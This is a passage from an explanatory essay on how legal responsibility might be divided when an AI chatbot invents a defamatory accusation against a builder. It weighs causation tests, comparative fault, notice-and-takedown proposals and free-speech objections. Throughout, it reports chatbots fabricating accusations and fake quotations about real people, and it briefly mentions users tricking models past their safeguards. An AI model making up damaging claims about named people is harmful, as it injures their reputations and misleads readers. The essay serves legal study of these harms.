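American courts have faced a similar problem with drugs and chemicals, which often raise the risk of a disease that also has other causes. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's limb defects. About one baby in a thousand had such a defect without the drug. The Ninth Circuit held that under California law the families had to show that the drug had more than doubled that rate. They lost because none of their experts could say that it had.

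The reasoning uses the same arithmetic as the rerun test. A civil plaintiff must usually show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. If a drug exactly doubles a risk, half of the cases among people who took it are due to the drug. If the drug more than doubles the risk, any one case is more likely than not to be due to it. In the illustration, the homeowner's leading question multiplied the risk of a false answer by 20, far more than double. If the neutral question had produced 30 false answers instead of 2, the leading question would have raised the risk by only a third, and its wording would account for a quarter of the errors.

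Scientists are uneasy about this step from a group to an individual. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for judges, points out that studies of populations don't establish what caused one person's disease. It describes the doubling rule as an attempt by courts and commentators to fit scientific evidence to a legal standard. Some statisticians would object that if 60% of the balls in a box are blue, a ball already drawn but hidden is either blue or not, so it makes no sense to call it 60% likely to be blue. The chapter adds that courts disagree about whether a doubling is required or is only a starting point.

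The *Daubert* court acknowledged that its rule would be unjust to some people. If a drug raises the risk of a disease by half, it causes a third of the cases among patients who take it, yet none of those patients can win damages on that evidence alone. Compensating every patient who fell ill would be unfair to the company, since most would have fallen ill anyway. Applied to chatbots, the rule would let a company blame the homeowner for every false answer if the wording more than doubled the risk, and for none if it slightly less than doubled it.

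The court also allowed evidence about the individual to change the odds. A study might find that smoking multiplies a risk by only 1.5 in the general population, but a plaintiff who smokes but doesn't drink might show that it more than doubles the risk among non-drinkers. A chat log can provide this kind of evidence. If the false answer about the builder repeated an unusual phrase from the homeowner's question, the question's wording was probably involved, whatever its average effect. If the answer accused him of something the question never mentioned, that would be evidence against the wording's involvement.

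This test works better on chatbots than on drugs. Researchers can't ethically give pregnant women a suspect drug to see what happens, so they compare women who chose to take it with women who didn't, and the groups may differ in other ways. With a chatbot, they can ask both questions thousands of times under the same conditions. No court appears to have used such a test to decide a dispute over a chatbot's answer. Judges do have more technical guidance than they had in *Walters*, because the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) includes a new guide on artificial intelligence.

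### Why a high share doesn't settle fault

Even a share of 95% would show only that the homeowner's wording was probably a cause, not that the homeowner was at fault. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for law students, gives the example of a couple whose child grows up to be a pilot and crashes a plane with a passenger aboard. The crash would not have happened if the couple had not had the child, but nobody would hold them responsible for it.

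The homeowner is closer to the accident than those parents, but the same test results can also count against the developer. Its model confirmed an invented investigation in 40% of runs when asked a question that mistaken customers can be expected to ask.

The test can also compare products. Suppose a rival company's chatbot gives only 5 false answers in 100 runs of the same leading question. By the same formula, (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.40, or about 88%, of the false answers are due to the choice of model. This share and the 95% due to the wording add up to more than 100% because most of the false answers needed both the leading question and the weaker model, so both shares count them. A court therefore could not simply charge the homeowner 95% of the damages and leave the company with the rest.

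The comparison with a rival would give the builder evidence of what a more careful company would have done, which Walters lacked. The company could answer that the rival's chatbot denies every accusation, including true ones, so the builder's expert should also ask both chatbots about builders whom the state did investigate.

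## How should responsibility be divided?

Several legal scholars would hold a chatbot company liable for careless design and a user liable for careless posting. They disagree about how much the wording of an honest question should matter, and about what a company must know before it owes the target anything. Both disagreements affect the builder. The homeowner believed the rumour about a state investigation, asked the chatbot why it had happened, and posted the invented answer without the question. If the homeowner had been lying, nearly all the theories would agree on the result.

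### Principles for dividing responsibility

A common starting point is that people should answer for what they knew and controlled, because it seems unfair to blame someone for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent. In the builder's case, though, the company controlled the model but knew nothing about the builder, while the homeowner knew where the accusation came from but couldn't control the details the model added. In *Whodunit?*, a law student's article, Pearson (2026) gives more weight to control, because developers understand their models better than anyone else and probably want to keep the designs secret, so nobody else is in a position to fix them.

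Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) warn in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that tying liability to knowledge might also discourage companies from finding out what their models produce. A company that pays people to correct its model makes the model safer, but it also creates evidence that it knew about the danger.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, regardless of blame, to keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a year that accuse someone by name, and an automatic check costs the company half a cent per question, or $5,000 in total. If users post 1% of the answers, and checking each one takes a phone call that costs $3 of their time, the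 calls would cost $30,000, so the company could prevent the harm more cheaply. If users post only 0.1% of the answers, the calls would cost $3,000, which is less than the company would spend, so the responsibility would fall on the users.

Nobody seems to have the real numbers. The calculation also assumes that both checks work equally well, though a call to the attorney general's office is probably more reliable. But a check before posting doesn't help when a customer reads the answer privately and cancels a contract. A rule also changes behaviour only if people know about it, and a company with lawyers is much more likely to know than a homeowner.

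Some precautions look easy to take. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a 2023 post by Eugene Volokh, describes asking ChatGPT for ten American law professors convicted of crimes. ChatGPT named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism, then withdrew the claim and apologised when Volokh asked for more detail. He suggests that a chatbot could automatically recheck any answer that accuses a person of misconduct, and that quotation marks could be removed if most of the quotations turn out to be fake, because they make an invented accusation look real. Rechecking wouldn't always work, since ChatGPT repeated its story about Mark Walters when the journalist challenged it, so a check against court records would be safer.

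Dividing damages by comparative fault avoids choosing a single culprit, which suits a harm that required a bad question, a bad answer and a careless post. But the shares are hard to quantify. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants recorded whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it, and then divided the fault. When their answers ranked one party above another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when their answers about two parties were identical, the two shares came within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Jurors seem to be better at ranking parties by fault than at assigning the percentages that determine damages.

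Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose drawing a graph of how developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another, using the system's safety design as evidence of how careful its makers were. In the builder's case, the graph could show that the homeowner supplied the accusation and the model added the details, but someone would still have to decide how much each contribution mattered.

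Another principle is that the maker remains responsible when the misuse was foreseeable. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that any sensible designer knows some people will use a chatbot to defame others, and add that ChatGPT already has instructions to refuse such requests. Similarly, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about AI agents that injure people, argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because the exact chain of events was new.

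Foreseeability is a difficult test to apply because almost any misuse is foreseeable if described generally enough. Henderson and colleagues suggest that someone who uses an elaborate trick to get past a model's safeguards may break the chain of responsibility, and that the case against that person grows stronger the more they modify the system. They add that the company might still be negligent if reasonable precautions would have stopped the trick.

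Under the simplest principle, whoever chose to publish is responsible. Without the post, the neighbours would never have read the accusation, and the homeowner could have stopped at any point before posting. This principle also treats a rumour from a chatbot like a rumour from a cousin. Pearson's counterexample is an elderly blogger who unknowingly relies on AI, posts an invented scandal that goes viral, and faces several defamation suits. The builder would also have nobody to sue if customers read a false answer but never posted it.

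### How much the wording should count

Henderson and colleagues consider four prompts that might make a model accuse a man called Brian Lee of a crime. A user could ask what the model can tell them about him, ask what crimes he has committed, request factual support for the argument that he committed a robbery on a particular night, or request a story about a robber with his name. If the general question produces a false accusation, the system has made a false factual claim, and the same is probably true of the question about his crimes. A user who requests the story knows it is fiction. If they then post it as fact, they may be liable, but the company shouldn't be.

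They find the request for factual support ambiguous, because the model might be helping to write a story or backing up something the user believes. The homeowner's question also assumed the accusation was true, but the homeowner wanted an explanation of a real event, not a story or a one-sided argument, so the answer was closer to a factual claim.

Ayres and Balkin would require users to take reasonable care in wording a prompt and in deciding whether to share the answer. They would treat it as actual malice if a user designed a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, "whether or not it is true". This seems right for someone who doesn't care about the truth, since actual malice includes reckless disregard for it. Courts would need to distinguish that person from a reporter who asks for a mayor's worst scandals and then checks them.

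The duty to word prompts carefully adds little when the answer stays private, because the answer harms nobody until someone posts or acts on it. The duty matters more on X, where Grok replies in public and the wording of the question may be the last thing the user controls before strangers read the answer.

How much care is reasonable also depends on how good the model is. Ayres and Balkin thought relying on the best models without checking was unwarranted in 2024, but expected that it might one day be reasonable. The *Walters* ruling gave weight to the journalist's familiarity with ChatGPT's limits, and Tedone asks whether courts will keep giving weight to warnings as people come to trust AI more. If chatbots become so accurate that a homeowner can reasonably believe them, the homeowner's share of the blame for a rare error should shrink, and a standard warning should protect the company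 less.

Pearson would go further and protect users from liability for mere negligence. A plaintiff would have to show at least recklessness, which Pearson defines as thinking of the danger and ignoring it. Three kinds of user would lose this protection: people with expertise in AI, people who had already seen the same model cause similar harm, and people who deliberately used a model obviously designed to be dangerous. Liability for careless use would move to the company that sells the product.

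An honest homeowner would probably escape liability under this rule. But Pearson's main reason for it, that AI is new and hard to understand, weakens as more people learn that chatbots make things up. The rule also treats the harm as something the AI did, although a person posted the screenshot. Phoning the builder before calling him a fraud takes little technical knowledge. If a state adopted the protection for users without the matching liability for companies, the builder might have nobody to sue.

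*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a paper on copyright, suggests that the company should pay for copying whenever the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Courts would then not have to reconstruct each user's prompts. Defamation has no equally simple test, because an invented accusation may never have appeared in the training data.

### What a company has to know

Liability in American defamation law depends on the defendant's state of mind, but a chatbot doesn't have one and its makers rarely know about a particular answer. *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes Volokh's solution, which is to notify the company. The person the false claim is about sends evidence, for example that a quotation doesn't appear in the newspaper the chatbot cited. An employee checks the evidence and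 adds the false claim to a list, and software blocks new answers that match it. If the company does nothing and the chatbot keeps repeating the claim, the company is knowingly or recklessly publishing a falsehood, so even a public figure could win a lawsuit.

Volokh compares the company to a reporter who calls the subject of a story before publication and is told that the story is false. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's failure to listen to tapes that might have disproved its story could count as evidence of actual malice. Volokh also notes that bookshops can be liable for a libellous book once they know what is in it. He wouldn't require the company to investigate when a credible source made the accusation and the target disputes it, because the company would then have to judge who was right.

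Volokh admits that the filter would block some true statements and miss some reworded lies. Meta's failed fix for the false claims about Robby Starbuck suggests that correcting even one person's case can be difficult. Volokh isn't worried about users who deliberately get round the filter, because they would know the result was unreliable and be less likely to believe it. That is true of the user, but not of a neighbour who sees a screenshot without knowing how the user got the answer.

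Volokh's theory of liability after notice doesn't rule out earlier liability for careless design, but some proposals do. Under the proposal in an article published by the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, a company would keep its Section 230 protection unless the plaintiff showed, among other things, that the company unreasonably failed to act after receiving notice. The builder lost two clients before he knew of the accusation, so under this rule he could recover nothing from the company for those contracts. The rule would encourage companies to answer complaints but give them little reason to prevent the first error.

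Henderson and colleagues worry that the state-of-mind rules could excuse companies from nearly all defamation claims, at least over public figures. They would drop those rules for AI output and make a company liable only if it failed to use standard methods to reduce falsehoods. Companies that followed agreed best practices would be safe from suits. These practices might include a process for removing persistent errors after a complaint, with safeguards against abuse. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that people have invented lawsuits and court judgments to make internet companies take down information they disliked.

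A company could probably predict this standard's requirements more easily than a jury's view of reasonable care. The standard's weakness, as Goldman noted of *Walters*, is that the leading companies largely set it themselves.

Ayres and Balkin also prefer objective standards. They compare a chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless reporter, because it doesn't research a subject before writing about it. Each company that trained the model, adapted it or offered it to the public would owe care according to its role. These duties would include testing, filtering and updating the system, and a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law already reaches this result when a design defect leads to a defamatory answer.

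*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors that would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the AI a legal person. This might help a public figure who has to prove intent. The builder would gain little from it, because he is a private person and has to prove only carelessness.

### The free-speech objection

Negligence liability could lead companies to block accurate chatbot answers about people, a problem Volokh describes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. Juries may struggle to decide between rival experts on software design, and defending a suit is expensive even for a company that wins, so companies might restrict any answer that names a real person. A new competitor might not be able to afford the lawyers and insurance that OpenAI could.

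Newspapers also face negligence suits, but a reporter can check each story and usually knows whether its subject is a public official. An AI company can't check each answer by hand, and in 2023 Volokh thought a chatbot probably couldn't tell reliably whether someone was a public figure. Precautions meant to protect private people could therefore weaken answers about public officials. Volokh considers limiting negligent-design claims to physical injury and property damage, which would exclude harm to reputation.

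Volokh also quotes the best-known reply, from the Supreme Court justice Byron White, that other businesses "must pay for the damage they cause as a cost of doing business". Courts have generally allowed claims about badly designed products even though this hinders innovation, partly because the threat of liability encourages safer designs. Volokh calls the choice hard and sees good arguments on both sides.

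Ayres and Balkin argue that the law protects speakers who make honest mistakes because people might otherwise censor themselves. A computer program has no liberty of its own to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. They also disagree with scholars who argue that AI output deserves protection for the sake of its readers, pointing out that courts don't excuse a malicious libel just because readers might have wanted to see it.

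Their reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company that runs the program could still withhold information from its users out of fear. Henderson and colleagues accept that a strict rule might produce chatbots that give only flattering answers about people, or conceal the truth about a sexual predator. That is one reason they propose a safe harbour instead of making companies pay for every error.

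Volokh, Henderson and Lemley also argued together that free-speech protection should extend to AI output. People can therefore agree that the First Amendment covers such output and still disagree about what a defamation plaintiff must prove. Volokh's *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) likewise concludes that AI output is probably protected but remains subject to defamation law.

### When one party cannot pay

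How a jury divides fault matters less if everyone can pay. Suppose the builder's losses are $90,000, and a jury finds the homeowner 70% at fault, the developer 20%, and the home-repair website that rented the model 10%. The homeowner has no money. If each party owes only its own share, the builder collects $18,000 from the developer and $9,000 from the website, but cannot recover the remaining $63,000.

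Under joint and several liability, the builder could collect the whole $90,000 from either company. The company that paid could try to recover part of the money from the others, but would bear the loss if they couldn't pay. Some states compromise by letting only a party with a large share of the fault, often 51%, owe the whole amount. Neither company's share is that large here, so the builder would again collect $27,000. But if the jury had found the developer 51% at fault instead of 50%, the most it could owe would have risen from $45,000 to $90,000.

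Courts can also redistribute the unpaid share. If they did so in proportion to fault, the developer, which was twice as much at fault, would owe $60,000 and the website $30,000. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this is much more common in modern American law than dividing an unpaid share equally. Their examples include Utah, which redistributes the fault of people with legal immunity when that fault is below 40%. Such a rule could matter if a jury blamed strangers or a host platform that Section 230 protects.

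Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause harm that can't be divided between them. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally limit each defendant's liability to its own share but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. They argue that jurors sometimes shift the AI's share of the blame to a user, who is less likely than the company to be able to pay.

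The researchers tested whether jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay everyone's share. They explained the payment rules to some participants and let them revise their verdicts. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Participants whose verdicts crossed it rarely admitted that money was the reason. One raised a company's share of fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming for the first time that the company had given the user reason to think the data was safe.

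The experiment suggests that such verdicts would be uncommon, though it involved individuals working online and no defamation cases. A stronger objection is that the rule could be unfair. A small website that was 10% at fault could owe $90,000 because a homeowner couldn't pay. The researchers also accept that their rule might slow innovation by smaller companies. The rule wouldn't help against a rival who lied on purpose, since they propose it only for unintentional harm.

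### Five versions of the builder's case

The principles are easier to compare when the facts change one at a time. In the neutral version, the homeowner asks "Has the state ever investigated this builder?" and posts the invented answer. The leading version is the original story with the cropped screenshot. In the malicious version, a rival asks for a news report about a fraud investigation he knows never happened, then posts the report. In the satirical version, a user posts a comic story, clearly labeled as a joke, about the builder bribing an inspector with garden gnomes, and a stranger crops out the label and presents the story as news. In the last version, the builder has sent the company proof that there was no investigation, but the chatbot repeats the accusation to a new customer, who posts it.

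This table shows who bears most of the responsibility under each principle.

| Version | Knowledge and control | Cheapest prevention | Comparative fault | Foreseeable misuse | Choice to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, invented answer | Company | Company, unless few users post | Company, then homeowner | Company | Homeowner |
| Leading question, prompt cropped out | Homeowner and company | Company, unless few users post | Homeowner, then company | Company | Homeowner |
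| Request for a false accusation | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival, and company if it had weak safeguards | Rival |
| Satire without its label | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger |
| Repeated after notice | Company | Company | Company, then customer | Company | Customer |

The principles agree most about the malicious and satirical versions, because in each, one person had the knowledge, the easiest means of prevention and the final decision. The rival knew the report was false, so the company didn't deceive him, but it could still share some blame if its chatbot wrote a realistic accusation against a named person without resistance. The satirist did what a careful person would do, and the stranger turned the joke into a factual claim. People who later copied the cropped version in good faith would deserve much less blame.

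These principles disagree about the honest homeowner because they serve different purposes. Calabresi's test is meant to reduce future accidents, so it compares precautions across many conversations, and one company can often protect thousands of targets at once. Comparative fault concerns how these particular people behaved, so the crop and the unchecked rumour count against the homeowner. The publication principle makes the poster responsible in every version, which is clear but treats the neutral homeowner and the lying rival alike. Defamation law distinguishes them by how careful or honest each was.

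If the homeowner in the version with the leading question cancelled a contract after reading the answer privately, only the company could owe the builder damages for that loss, because the homeowner would have published nothing. The company and the homeowner both contributed to the losses caused by the post, but the homeowner had more chances to prevent them. An honest mistake in the question seems a poor reason to excuse the company from responsibility for either kind of loss, because the company invites the public to ask about things they don't yet understand. The question's wording should matter more when the user knew the premise was false or worked hard to get a damaging answer.

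Once the company has been notified, nearly every consideration favors holding it responsible. It has proof that the accusation is false, it alone can change the system, and blocking a known claim takes little effort. If the chatbot invented a different accusation instead, the builder would face the same difficulty as Starbuck.

The builder might also send the proof to the homeowner, who leaves the original post online. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, courts haven't settled whether someone who posted a falsehood without fault becomes liable for failing to remove it. Volokh tentatively argues for liability, because a property owner can be liable for leaving defamatory material on a wall after learning that it is there. On that view, the homeowner could be liable for ignoring the builder's proof, even if believing the chatbot was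 reasonable at first.
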